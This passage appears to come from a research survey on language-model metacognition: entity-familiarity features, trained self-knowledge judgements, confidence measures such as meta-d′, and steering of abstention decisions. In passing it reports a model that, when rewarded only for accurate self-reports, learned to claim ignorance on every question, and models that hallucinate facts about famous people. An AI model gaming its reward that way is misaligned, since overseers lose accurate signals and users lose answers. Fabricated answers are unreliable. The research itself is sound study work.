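where P(yes) and P(no) are the probabilities of the two replies. The model judged 440 mathematics problems after seeing different amounts of its own solution. With only the problem to go on, J separated the problems it solved from those it did not with an AUC of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC rose to 0.66 with a quarter of the solution, 0.74 with three quarters and 0.91 with all of it.

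Most of the improvement came at the end, when a finished solution was available to the model. Checking a solution for mistakes is ordinary mathematics, which the model could do just as well if someone else had written the solution. The result therefore shows that written reasoning is a useful cue, but not that the model monitors the process that produced it.

The equivalent of Hampton's control is to ask the model for its decision before it has written anything, or to ask about its knowledge in a separate conversation from the question itself. This removes the written cues but not the cues that arise in the model's activations as it reads the question, such as recognition of a name.

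### Features that mark a name as known

A name can seem familiar even when no fact about the person or thing it refers to comes to mind. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of such recognition inside Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the other entities.

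Ferrando and colleagues analysed the activations with sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large set. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise. The researchers scored each feature by how often it was active on known names minus how often it was active on unknown ones. A feature active on 90 per cent of known names and 5 per cent of unknown ones would score 0.85. They then selected the features that scored well on all four kinds of entity.

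One of the selected features was active on "LeBron James", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". Another was active on "Wilson Brown", a made-up basketball player, and on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

Ferrando and colleagues tested what these features do with activation steering, which here means adding a feature's direction d to the model's internal activations x. The new activations are x + αd, where α sets the strength. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the smallest Gemma 2 model decline almost every question, including one about a well-known basketball player. Without steering, the model declined a question about Wilson Brown, but strengthening the known-entity feature made it invent an answer.

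The steering added a direction about twice as large as the activations themselves, so it might have caused effects that never occur naturally. A second experiment provides better evidence that the model normally uses the unknown-entity feature. When the researchers altered the model's weights so that no part of it could write to the feature's direction, the model declined far fewer questions about unknown entities.

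The features also affect how the model retrieves facts. Attention heads are the parts of a model that move information between tokens, and some carry facts about a name to the position where the model writes its answer. These heads attended less to the name when the researchers strengthened the unknown-entity feature, and more when they strengthened the known-entity one. Familiarity may therefore help control whether the model looks up a fact at all.

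*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) gives a related account of Claude 3.5 Haiku. It reports that the model declines to answer by default. When the model recognises a name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, known-entity features suppress this default and it answers. The default stays in place when the name is unfamiliar.

This arrangement closely resembles the simulated rat's constant tendency to decline. The model declines unless familiarity stops it, so it does not need to detect its own ignorance. The important question is whether that familiarity represents something about the name or about the model's knowledge.

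### When a famous name gets a false answer

Mistakes about famous people help show what familiarity represents. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) studied four versions of Bielik, a Polish language model, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The models answered questions of the form "Who is this person?" about 42 famous athletes, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones.

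Before a model began to answer, a linear probe on its activations distinguished the famous athletes from the invented ones almost perfectly, even in the smallest model. The accuracy of the models' answers depended much more on size. Brzezinka sampled five answers about each famous athlete and counted the athletes for whom all five were correct. From the smallest model to the largest, the totals were 0, 2, 10 and 19 out of 42. Under more lenient marking, which allowed omissions and unfinished sentences, they were 6, 16, 24 and 33.

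The smaller models mostly identified famous athletes correctly but added achievements the athletes had never had. These included a world championship title for the Polish footballer Robert Lewandowski. Sentences that introduce famous athletes often list their honours, so a model that recognised Lewandowski's name but had not learned his record may have supplied a likely honour.

The familiarity signal was correct if it represented Lewandowski as well known, but wrong if it represented the model as able to describe him accurately. The rest of the results favour the first interpretation. The smallest model didn't give consistently correct answers about any of the famous athletes, so a signal of whether it could describe people reliably should hardly have distinguished them from invented ones, but its activations did so almost perfectly. Brzezinka also found it much harder to predict which answers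 about famous athletes would be right than to distinguish those athletes from invented ones, and no measure predicted correct answers consistently across the models.

Brzezinka found two refusals and one hedge in 2,520 answers, a third of which were about invented athletes, so familiarity seems to have had almost no influence on whether these models declined to answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, familiarity can lead directly to a false answer. For example, the name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy may be familiar enough to suppress the default refusal even when the model lacks the fact it needs.

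The forum post *Entity Recognition Feature Steering in Gemma 2 2B* describes a similar case, in which the model recognized an entity but was wrong about it. When asked in Arabic, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering its entity features still worked on this false answer.

The features that Ferrando and colleagues found may represent fame rather than what the model knows. Although the study defined "known" by the model's own success, models usually know more about famous things, so a feature that represented fame would also have scored well. Most people who know the Beatles could also tell "Yellow Submarine" from "Turquoise Submarine", because only the first is famous.

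They also found a feature that predicted whether a Gemma model's answers would be wrong, with an AUC of 0.73. The feature was active on text about missing information of any kind, such as a news report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. This suggests that it represents that something is unknown, but not necessarily that the model doesn't know it.

### Training a feeling of knowing

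Psychologists use the term "feeling of knowing" for a person's sense that they know an answer they have not yet recalled. Fu and colleagues studied whether a similar judgement in language models updates when a model learns new facts. They do not claim that the models feel anything.

Ordinary training on 5,000 trivia questions raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on them from 68 to 87 per cent. But the AUC of its judgements about whether it could answer them fell from 0.70 to 0.46, because it now judged that it could answer almost all of them. If these judgements simply reflected which answers the model could produce, they should still have distinguished the questions it could answer from those it could not. However, the training also reduced accuracy on new questions from 67 to 55 per cent, so it may have damaged the model more generally.

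Fu and colleagues' alternative method has three stages:

1. The model answers each question 32 times. The researchers correct the wrong answers but leave the surrounding words as the model wrote them, and train it only on the answers. They save copies of the model as it learns.
2. A separate set of adjustable weights learns to reply to "Can you answer this question correctly?" The right reply depends on the copy. It may be "no" for an early copy and "yes" for a later one that has learned the fact.
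3. The model writes some brief reasoning, judges whether it can answer, and then either answers or explains why it cannot. It earns the largest reward for judging that it can answer and then doing so correctly.

On 1,000 new questions, the AUC of the model's judgements was 0.69 before training, 0.60 after the first stage, 0.77 after the second and 0.81 after the third.

The second stage is useful because the public cues in a question are the same for every copy, so they cannot show when the reply should change from "no" to "yes". The reply has to depend on something that changes as the model learns. This could be the strength of the answer, but it could also be familiarity with the question, because later copies have trained on it for longer.

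The trained judgement also needed updating as the model learned new facts. When Fu and colleagues taught the model two further batches of facts without retraining the judgement, the judgement's AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.75. The model judged that it could answer 75 per cent of the new questions it got wrong, up from 46 per cent.

### Confidence without correctness

Fu and colleagues then tested which cues the trained judgement depended on. They sampled 16 answers to each of 5,000 trivia questions and kept the 1,149 questions on which all 16 were wrong. J averaged 0.41 when the most common wrong answer made up no more than a fifth of the sample, and 0.81 when it made up more than four fifths.

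Differences in correctness cannot explain this rise, because the model got none of the answers right. The judgement seems to depend partly on how strongly the model favours a single answer. The overall correlation was weak, at 0.24, and only 31 questions were in the most consistent group. If the model represented how peaked its distribution over answers was, that representation would have been accurate on these questions, even though the answers were false. But a question might also have encouraged both the repeated mistake and the high judgement, for example by mentioning a famous person whom people often credit with someone else's work.

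In another test, the researchers put short pieces of text before 1,460 questions, after removing any text that contained the right answer:

| Text before the question | Average J | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 41% |
| Unrelated words | 0.18 | 42% |
| Related words | 0.67 | 48% |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.30 | 44% |
| Correct related sentences | 0.68 | 51% |
| Incorrect related sentences | 0.77 | 40% |

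Fu and colleagues emphasise that J was 0.49 higher with related words than with unrelated ones. Most of this difference came from unrelated words lowering J. Related words raised it by only 0.075 compared with no words, and some of that rise was justified, since accuracy also improved. The unrelated words and the incorrect sentences are better evidence that the judgement relies on fallible cues, because unrelated words greatly reduced J without reducing accuracy, and incorrect sentences increased J while accuracy fell slightly.

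These results suggest that the judgement depends on how well the surrounding text fits the question. They do not show whether the text affects the judgement directly or by changing the model's answers. Unrelated words might make the answers less consistent without making the model less accurate overall. Researchers could check this by sampling 16 answers under each condition and comparing their consistency.

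Fu and colleagues did not run these tests on the same model before its training, and they acknowledge that this limits what they can conclude. The training may have taught the model to rely on these cues, since they often predict success, or the model may already have relied on them. Without the comparison, the results are evidence about one trained judgement, not about language models in general.

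### How far trained self-knowledge transfers

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) trained models to report whether they know an answer. They asked each trivia question in two separate conversations, once for the answer and once only for whether the model knew it, so the model could not use its written answer as a cue.

In each of 750 rounds, the researchers made 32 versions of the model by adding random noise to its weights, then moved the weights towards the versions that scored best. A version earned one point for a correct answer and one for a report that matched its performance. When the researchers rewarded only the match under the same settings, the model learned to answer "I don't know" to every question, which made its reports of ignorance true.

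Park and colleagues measured self-knowledge with a statistic called d′:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of correctly answered questions that the model claimed to know, F is the share of wrongly answered ones that it claimed to know, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A d′ of 0 means the reports are uninformative. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 claimed to know about 23 per cent of the questions it got right and 15 per cent of those it got wrong, for a d′ of about 0.3. After training, the figures were 71 and 31 per cent, and d′ was about 1.0.

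A model cannot get a high d′ just by being accurate and confident. Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered 93 per cent of the questions correctly and claimed to know 96 per cent of them. Its reports matched its performance 91 per cent of the time, but its d′ was only 0.68.

The skill transferred to questions outside the training set. On three other sets of factual questions, the 3-billion-parameter model's d′ rose from 0.27 to 1.17, from 0.34 to 0.84 and from 0.19 to 0.60. On school science questions that require reasoning, it rose only from 0.25 to 0.39. A smaller model, trained only in English, improved its d′ from 0.08 to 0.29 in Chinese, from 0.27 to 0.42 in Korean and from 0.49 to 0.63 in Spanish, although it could answer fewer than 10 per cent of the questions in any of these languages.

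It also transferred to a different way of declining to answer. When the prompt invited the 3-billion-parameter model to write "I don't know" instead of answering, its choices matched its performance on 78 per cent of questions, up from 60 per cent. Transfer in the opposite direction is less certain. Park and colleagues tried an existing method that trains models to refuse questions they cannot answer. It greatly improved refusals, but d′ on the separate question about knowledge fell from 0.44 to −0.24.

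Park and colleagues used invented facts because a general sense of which facts are obscure would also transfer to new questions. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on half the questions in a set about fictional events, then trained its self-knowledge on ordinary trivia. Its accuracy on the fictional questions was about 51 per cent, and its d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65. They conclude that the model was not relying on familiarity.

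This conclusion is too strong. The model had trained on half the questions and got about half of the full set right, so its correct answers may mostly have been to questions it had seen. If so, it could have predicted its success just by recognising those questions. The result still suggests that the reports depended on something the model had acquired in training, because nobody could tell from the invented facts alone which ones it had learned.

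A better test would make all the villages equally familiar but teach only some of the answers. Researchers could train a model on articles about 1,000 fictional villages and name the mayors of only half the villages, chosen at random. The articles would be equally long and mention each village equally often. A model that relied on familiarity with the village would claim to know all the mayors, while one that responded to whether it could retrieve the name would claim to know only half.

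### Cues in human metamemory

People rely on cues to judge their own memories too. Fu and colleagues describe the psychologist Asher Koriat's account, in which people infer a feeling of knowing from what comes to mind rather than reading it directly from memory. In this account, the feeling grows with the amount and intensity of that information, whether or not it is correct. The psychologist Lynne Reder argues that people can quickly judge whether they know an answer from how familiar the question's terms are, before they have searched for the answer.

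These cues can mislead people. Park and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by Rhodes and Castel in which people saw words in large or small print and predicted which ones they would remember. They were more confident about the large words, but print size made no meaningful difference to their memory.

Dismissing a model's judgement just because it depends on familiarity or on how readily the model produces an answer would be unfair, because a standard that excluded every judgement based on cues would also exclude most human feelings of knowing. Fu and colleagues' model was more confident when it kept producing the same wrong answer, as Koriat's account would predict of a person.

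A defender of first-order explanations can accept that the system itself produces the cue, because the dispute is about what the subject takes the cue to indicate. Suppose a name in a quiz seems familiar to a contestant. She might conclude that the person is famous, which is a belief about the world, or that she knows something about him, which is a belief about her own memory. The familiarity might also make her press the buzzer without any belief about either. The cue is the same in all three cases, but only the belief about her memory is second-order.

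Ruling out familiarity, as Park and colleagues tried to do, would not show whether a model represents its own knowledge. A model could use familiarity to form such a representation, and it could also decline to answer without using familiarity or representing its knowledge.

Researchers can test what a cue indicates to a subject by explaining where the cue came from. If the contestant learns that she saw the name on a poster that morning, she can discount the feeling of familiarity, because it is no longer good evidence of what she knows. Researchers could similarly tell a model that the words preceding a question were chosen at random. If its judgement then recovered, the model might be treating the cue as evidence that it can reconsider. But the instruction might also just make the model attend less to those words, so a recovery would be only weak evidence of a second-order representation.

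The features Ferrando and colleagues found allow a more direct test. The team asked a Gemma model whether it was sure it knew various entities, and strengthening the known-entity feature made it slightly more likely to say "yes" about unknown ones. Researchers could also ask the model whether a typical basketball fan would know Wilson Brown. If the feature represents fame, strengthening it should make the model more likely to say "yes" about the fan as well as about itself. If it represents what the model knows, the effect should be much larger when the question is about the model.

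## Internal confidence signals and the decision to decline

Recognising a name may indicate whether a question is about someone famous or obscure, but not how likely a particular answer is to be right. The probability a model assigns to its top answer is a more specific signal. Researchers at Google DeepMind have tested whether models use such confidence signals to decide when to decline. They interpret their results using a distinction from research on human confidence, where "first-order" and "second-order" have slightly different meanings from those in the debate about animals.

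### Confidence from the same evidence or from separate evidence

In *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, Fleming and Daw (2017) model a person who judges whether something is moving left or right and then rates her confidence. Let d be the true direction, −1 for left and 1 for right. Her impression, X_act, is d plus random noise with standard deviation σ. She answers a = 1 ("right") if X_act is above zero and a = −1 ("left") otherwise. Her confidence, z, is the probability that her answer is correct.

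In the first-order model, the same impression produces the answer and the confidence:

z = P(d = a | X_act)

If both directions are equally likely, her confidence that her answer is right is 1 / [1 + e^(−2|X_act|/σ²)]. When σ is 1, an impression of 0.5 gives a confidence of 0.73. An impression of 0 gives the minimum confidence, 0.5, so she can be unsure but can never conclude that she has probably just made a mistake, because evidence that favoured the other answer would have changed her answer too.

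In the second-order model, her confidence depends on a separate impression, X_conf, which is correlated with X_act, and on the answer she gave:

P(d | X_conf, a) ∝ P(d | X_conf) × P(a | X_conf, d)

Her confidence is the value of this expression for the direction she chose, after scaling the values for left and right so that they add up to 1. The last term is the chance that she would have given her answer if the true direction were d. To calculate it, she averages over the values that X_act might have had:

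P(a | X_conf, d) = ∫ P(a | X_act) P(X_act | X_conf, d) dX_act

Suppose both impressions have a noise of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. She has answered "right", but X_conf is −1, which on its own makes "right" only 12 per cent likely. Her answer is some evidence for "right", because with this X_conf she would give it 50 per cent of the time if the movement were rightward and 12 per cent of the time if it were leftward. Combining the two gives a confidence of about 0.35, so she thinks she has probably made a mistake. If X_conf is 0, it favours neither direction, and her confidence of 0.72 comes entirely from her answer. When the two impressions are identical, the second-order model reduces to the first-order one.

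Fleming and Daw also describe a postdecisional model, in which new evidence arrives after the choice and adds to the old. The models make different predictions:

| | First-order | Postdecisional | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| She can judge that her answer was probably wrong | No | Yes | Yes |
| Giving an answer changes her confidence | No | No | Yes |

Some human evidence supports the second-order model's distinctive prediction. In two experiments, *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* found that people's confidence became more informative when they could use information about their own response.

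"Second-order" here describes how a system calculates its confidence, not what the confidence is about. Fleming and Daw point out that the calculation is equivalent to judging somebody else's performance. A colleague who saw the same movement and heard the answer could use the same formula. The exact calculation does involve inferring X_act, the state that produced the choice, and the result could be a second-order representation in the sense of the animal debate. But a system might instead learn which combinations of X_conf and answer are usually right, without inferring X_act.

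A system can also have a second-order representation even when its confidence is exactly what the first-order model predicts. This would be true of a monitor that represented X_act perfectly. *Judgments of agency are affected by sensory noise without recruiting metacognitive processing* draws a related distinction between giving noisy cues less weight and estimating how noisy one's own senses are. Only estimating the noise requires people to represent their own processing.

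### Meta-d′ and its ratio to d′

Researchers often use a statistic called meta-d′ to summarise how informative a subject's confidence is. In the example, d′ measures how well the person distinguishes right from left. The formula is the same one that Park and colleagues applied to reports of knowledge, but H is now the share of rightward trials that she calls "right", and F is the share of leftward trials that she calls "right". Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal first-order observer would need for its confidence to separate correct answers from incorrect ones as well as hers does.

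The ratio meta-d′/d′ therefore compares her confidence with her performance. A ratio of 1 means her confidence is as informative as the evidence behind her answers allows. If her d′ is 2 and her meta-d′ is 1, the ratio is 0.5, and her confidence reflects only some of that information. Without this adjustment, a subject could appear better at judging its own answers just because it was better at the task.

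Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring the metacognition of AI*, estimated the ratio for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium. The models judged whether a text was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the". Every ratio was below 1. On the missing-word task, GPT-5's d′ was more than twice that of either other model, but its advantage in the ratio was too uncertain to be practically significant.

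The first-order model predicts a ratio of 1. Extra evidence can push the ratio above 1 in both the postdecisional and second-order models, so a high ratio does not identify the mechanism. The second-order model can also produce a ratio below 1 if X_conf is noisy.

A model can achieve a high ratio of meta-d′ to d′ by basing its confidence only on a public cue, such as a question's topic. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, half on an easy topic, where it is right 98 per cent of the time, and half on a hard one, where it is right 55 per cent of the time. It reports high confidence on every question on the easy topic and low confidence on every question on the hard one. If it is equally accurate when the answer is yes and when it is no, its d′ is about 1.4 and its meta-d′ is about 3, which gives a ratio of about 2.

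### Measuring confidence before the model can decline

Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues ran a four-phase experiment in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. In the first phase, GPT-4o and three other models answered 1,000 factual questions with four options and no way to decline. One wrong option resembled the right answer, another was less similar and the third was unrelated.

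The researchers used the probability of each chosen answer as a measure of confidence. To correct for the models' overconfidence, they first divided the logits by a constant fitted on 1,000 separate questions (4.1 for GPT-4o). This flattens the probabilities without changing which answer is most likely.

The second phase added option 5 for declining. The prompt said that some questions might have no correct answer and told the model to choose 5 if it saw no "clearly correct answer", although every question did have one. GPT-4o declined 56.6 per cent of the questions. It was right on 69.1 per cent of those it answered, against 63.7 per cent when it had to answer everything, which is a small gain given how many it declined. If its answers had stayed the same, it would have been right on about 60 per cent of the questions it declined.

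Confidence from the first phase predicted declining much better than it improved accuracy. The researchers used a logistic model, which converts a weighted sum into a probability:

P(decline) = 1 / [1 + e^(−s)], where s = β₀ + β_C × confidence + β_D × difficulty

The β values are weights that the researchers fitted to GPT-4o's decisions. With confidence as the only predictor, β₀ was 2.75 and β_C was −4.87. With these weights, the predicted rate of declining is 69 per cent at a confidence of 0.4 and 24 per cent at 0.8.

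The researchers compared confidence with three other predictors. They measured a question's difficulty by how often GPT-4o was right over 20 attempts with the options rearranged. A retrieval score measured how closely Wikipedia text matched the question. The third predictor was an embedding of the question, reduced to ten components. A predictor's standardised effect is the change in s when that predictor rises by one standard deviation. The standardised effect of confidence was 0.99, roughly ten times that of difficulty, the retrieval score or the strongest embedding component.

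The researchers estimated that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77 per cent. This estimate depends on the other predictors, since the weights for confidence alone give 2.75/4.87, or about 56 per cent. The full statistical model left much of GPT-4o's behaviour unexplained, with a pseudo-R² of 0.139, where 0 means no better than always predicting the average rate of declining.

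The ten embedding components control only weakly for cues in the question. They captured only 23 per cent of the variation in the embeddings, and three of them still predicted declining when the statistical model included confidence. Seo and colleagues, by contrast, used the whole embedding in the small predictor that anticipated LLaMA's errors. The retrieval score was also crude, because the search found no usable text for 32 per cent of the questions.

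One result from Gemma 3 27B partly answers this concern. Its activations at the end of the question, before the options appeared, contained almost no information about its later confidence. Confidence therefore seems to depend on how the model processes the options, not just on the topic. But an outside observer can read the options too, and some sets of wrong answers are easier to rule out than others.

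A more basic difficulty is that the probability of an answer is itself a measure of response strength. As the earlier softmax example showed, a model with a constant logit for declining will decline when its answers are weak. If declining has a logit of D and competes with a single answer whose logit is A, then

P(decline) = 1 / [1 + e^(−(D − A))]

If A rises in proportion to first-phase confidence and D is constant, the result is the researchers' logistic model. Its good fit therefore supports response competition as much as a process that compares confidence with a threshold.

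### Steering the decision

The third phase tested whether changing a model's internal state would change how often it declined. The researchers used Gemma, whose activations they could alter. For questions that it had chosen to answer and got right, they calculated the margin

m = C_best − C_decline

where C_best is the probability of the most likely answer and C_decline is the probability of option 5. They averaged the activations at the end of the prompt over 25 questions with large margins, and subtracted the average over 25 questions with small ones. They then added or subtracted the resulting direction while the model worked on 500 other questions.

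Without steering, Gemma declined about 28 per cent of these questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5 per cent, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0 per cent, averaged over layers 30 to 40. The added direction was never more than about 6 per cent as large as the activations, so it was much less likely than the far stronger steering by Ferrando and colleagues to push the model into an unnatural state.

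The researchers then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect of steering passed through particular intermediate variables. They attributed 67 per cent of the effect to a shift in probability between option 5 and the best answer, and 26 per cent to a change in policy, meaning how readily the model declined at a given C_best. When they controlled for difficulty, the share due to the probability shift was 71 per cent. They concluded that steering mainly changed the model's confidence rather than its rule for acting on it.

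This conclusion is weaker than it looks because the first intermediate variable is the change in m. Gemma always output the most probable option, so it declined whenever m was negative. Before steering, C_best averaged 0.37 and C_decline 0.25, a margin of 0.12. If steering moves them to 0.30 and 0.33, the margin becomes −0.03 and the model declines. A direction that only promoted option 5 would have the same effect, and the analysis would attribute much of it to confidence.

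The steering direction has a similar problem. Compared with the large-margin questions, the small-margin questions had a less probable best answer and a more probable option 5 (0.27 against 0.12). The direction might therefore represent confidence, a tendency to decline or a mixture of the two.

The researchers used second-phase activations because steering usually works best when the direction comes from the context where it will be applied. It would be useful to compare a direction from the first phase, when the model could not decline. If that direction changed both how much the model bet and how often it declined, a preference for option 5 alone could not plausibly explain the results.

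The experiment shows that an internal signal causes the model to decline. The signal is present before the model responds, and a small change to it greatly alters how often the model declines. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it does not show that anything in the model represents the signal. Of the three requirements for a second-order representation, the experiment mainly addresses use, and it leaves open whether the model uses the signal as information about its own uncertainty. The signal might just be the relative strength of the model's tendencies to answer and to decline.

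### Telling models how confident to be

In the fourth phase, the instructions told the model to rate its confidence silently and choose option 5 if this was below a threshold T, which ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. The researchers added T to the logistic model:

s = β₀ + β_T × T + β_C × confidence + β_D × difficulty

For GPT-4o, the threshold (T) and first-phase confidence had similar standardised effects, at 1.03 and 1.09. The model did not follow the threshold exactly. At 80 per cent confidence, it should have declined only when T was above 80, but it was already declining half the time when T was about 46.

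With the original instructions, Gemma declined fewer than 5 per cent of questions until the threshold reached 80 per cent. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the instructions and used one that made Gemma decline every question at a threshold of 100 per cent. Gemma's choices then followed both the threshold and its first-phase confidence. A model that can apply a threshold may therefore fail to do so because of how the prompt is worded.

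This flexibility is evidence against a fixed habit of declining particular questions, but it is consistent with response competition, because an instruction can raise the logit for declining on every question. In the equation, T would then contribute to D, while confidence would still measure A.

The researchers also argue that the threshold left the model's underlying confidence largely unchanged, since first-phase confidence predicted declining at every threshold. But they recorded that confidence before giving any threshold, so the instructions could not have altered it. When they measured confidence during the fourth phase, it did vary with the threshold. They think the instruction had already influenced this confidence. The same pattern would also arise because the probabilities of the five options sum to 1, so raising the probability of option 5 lowers the others.

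A related experiment shows how well answer strength alone can guide the decision to decline. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked an image-capable version of Qwen 2.5 to judge which of two patches had higher contrast. They then told it to withdraw its answer unless that answer was at least 60 per cent likely to be right. The model withdrew 87.7 per cent of its answers. Its accuracy was 92.2 per cent overall and 99.95 per cent on the answers it kept.

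The difference between the logits of the two answers predicted withdrawals with an AUC of 0.840, compared with 0.796 for the actual difference in contrast. Using both raised the AUC only to 0.843. The model made the same choice as a simple rule that withdraws the answers with the smallest logit differences on 91.6 per cent of trials, though even two rules that each withdrew 87.7 per cent of answers at random would agree on 78 per cent. The model was far too cautious, because 91.2 per cent of the answers it withdrew were right.

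Kumaran and colleagues also found that, as the evidence got stronger, the logit difference grew when the language model was right and shrank when it was wrong. The first-order model predicts this because, when the evidence is strong, noise can push the impression only slightly past the boundary to the wrong side, so errors come with low confidence. But Fleming and Daw show that the postdecisional and second-order models produce the same pattern. The result supports reading the logits as a measure of evidence. Kumaran and colleagues accept that language models may also compute other kinds of confidence.

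### Stated confidence as a second predictor

The finding that most favours a second-order reading concerns the confidence that models stated in words. After the first phase of the abstention experiment, the researchers showed each model the question, the options and its own answer in a separate prompt, and had it rate its confidence in that answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

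These ratings were worse than the answer probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. But they still helped to predict which questions the models would decline in the second phase:

| Model | AUC of answer probability | AUC of stated confidence | Gain from adding stated confidence | Gain from adding answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.061 | 0.067 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.064 | 0.031 |
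| DeepSeek 671B | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.043 | 0.087 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.035 | 0.031 |

The last two columns show how much pseudo-R² rose when the researchers added one measure to a model that already contained difficulty, the retrieval score, the embedding components and the other measure. All the gains were statistically significant.

The researchers reason that a model must evaluate its own earlier answer to produce these ratings. If declining depended only on how strongly the model favoured an answer, and the first-phase probability measured this perfectly, the ratings should have added nothing.

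However, the first-phase probability is an imperfect measure of answer strength. Adding option 5 and a warning changes the prompt, and GPT-4o's original choice remained the most probable of the four answers on only 82 per cent of questions. Stated confidence might be another imperfect measure of the same answer strength. Two such measures can predict better than one, so stated confidence could help predict when the model declines even if it reflects nothing beyond answer strength. The correlation between the two measures ranged from 0.32 to 0.43, which is compatible with this explanation.

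A public cue, such as how obscure a question sounds, could also produce the result. A model may both state low confidence and decline when a question sounds obscure. But obscurity might be a poor guide to whether the model is right, because the model can often pick the right answer by ruling out the others. Stated confidence would then predict declining better than it predicts correctness, as it did for these models. The embedding components and the retrieval score should capture some of this obscurity, but probably not all.

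Stated confidence sometimes predicts correctness well. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) found AUCs of 0.96 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.94 for Claude Sonnet 5 when the models gave their confidence along with short answers to trivia questions. These figures are imprecise because the study used only 99 questions and each model made fewer than ten errors. Still, they suggest that the weak link between confidence and correctness in the abstention study depended on its models, questions or prompts.

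### What activations contain before and after an answer

To look for a common source of both measures, the researchers used linear probes on Gemma's activations from just before it answered in the first phase. The probes explained 58 per cent of the variation in answer probability and 39 per cent of the variation in stated confidence. They explained substantial variation in each measure that the other measure did not, while adding either measure to the probes did little to improve their prediction of the other.

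The activations also helped to predict which questions Gemma would decline in the second phase. After the researchers controlled for both measures of confidence, the remaining information still predicted declining with an AUC of 0.77. This fell only to 0.75 when they also controlled for the probabilities of all four answers and their entropy. The researchers do not know what this information is, but it does not seem to be about whether the answers were right, since a separate probe for correctness did not improve the prediction once they controlled for confidence.

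The researchers conclude that answer probability and stated confidence are partial readings of a richer internal representation of confidence. They may be right, but each set of activations contains thousands of numbers and carries many kinds of information, so the probes might instead have found two unrelated signals or the cues from which the model later computes its confidence. The researchers write that the overall pattern is consistent with a second-order interpretation but does not uniquely establish it.

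Another study of Gemma makes a single shared representation less likely. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues steered the model at different points while it rated answers to trivia questions. Its stated confidence changed when they steered at the line break just after the answer, but not when they steered just before the answer, where the probes had found so much information. When the researchers replaced a high-confidence question's activations at the line break with those from a low-confidence question, the model's stated confidence fell more than when they used activations from another high-confidence question.

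A language model processes text from left to right, so the activations at the line break cannot depend on the request for a rating, which comes later in the prompt. Gemma therefore assesses its answer before anyone asks it to. This is evidence against Steyvers and Peters's suggestion that models may not form second-order evaluations of themselves unless prompted. This kind of assessment can explain how a model rates a finished answer, but not why it declines to give one, because a model that chooses option 5 has not written an answer to assess.

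Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, make the strongest claim for a second-order system. Gemma answered 7,227 trivia questions, then saw each of its answers and judged whether it was correct. It accepted 98 per cent of its right answers and rejected 32 per cent of its wrong ones. In the first-order model, a system cannot reject the answer it has just favoured. Among the wrong answers, answer probability did not predict which ones Gemma would reject (AUC 0.48), but stated confidence did (AUC 0.74).

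The signal after the answer also affected these judgements. Corrupting the model's representation of the answer reduced its d′ for detecting errors from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the original activations in one layer, at the line break alone, recovered about three quarters of the loss. Probes on these activations also weakly predicted which errors the model would correct on a second attempt (AUC 0.61), whereas the model's stated confidence and its judgements about the answer predicted this at close to chance.

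These results are strong evidence against the simplest first-order model, but they do not rule out the postdecisional model. A finished answer gives the language model something new to check, and recognising that a name does not fit a question can be easier than recalling the right name.

Kumaran and colleagues also showed Gemma wrong answers that it had not written. It detected these better than its own errors, with a d′ of 2.57 for plausible answers and 5.08 for unrelated ones, against 1.67 for its own. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the model had already favoured its own errors over the alternatives, but it shows that the checking process also works on answers the model did not write. The process may be second-order in Fleming and Daw's sense, since it judges a choice using partly separate evidence. But it could still represent only the question, the answer and whether they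 fit together, as a teacher might when marking a pupil's work.

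## Comparing self-prediction with an outside observer

A teacher can mark a pupil's work because the question and the answer are both in front of her. If a language model judges itself in the same way, from public information alone, another model with the same information should judge it just as well. Researchers can test this without listing every public cue. They ask one model to predict something about its own behaviour, ask a second model to predict the same thing about the first, and compare their accuracy:

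advantage of A = (accuracy of A predicting A) − (accuracy of B predicting A)

Suppose model A correctly predicts 70 of its own 100 answers and model B correctly predicts 60 of them. A's advantage is 10 points, but A may be better at predicting in general. To check, both models also predict B's answers. If A gets 65 of them right and B gets 55, B's advantage is −10 points, and A is the better predictor. If B gets 65 and A gets 55, both models have an advantage of 10 points, which a difference in general skill cannot explain.

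Xiao and colleagues ran this kind of test on Llama and Qwen, and neither model was noticeably better at predicting whether its own answers would be right. An earlier study found that models had a large advantage in predicting what their own answers would be.

### Models trained to predict themselves

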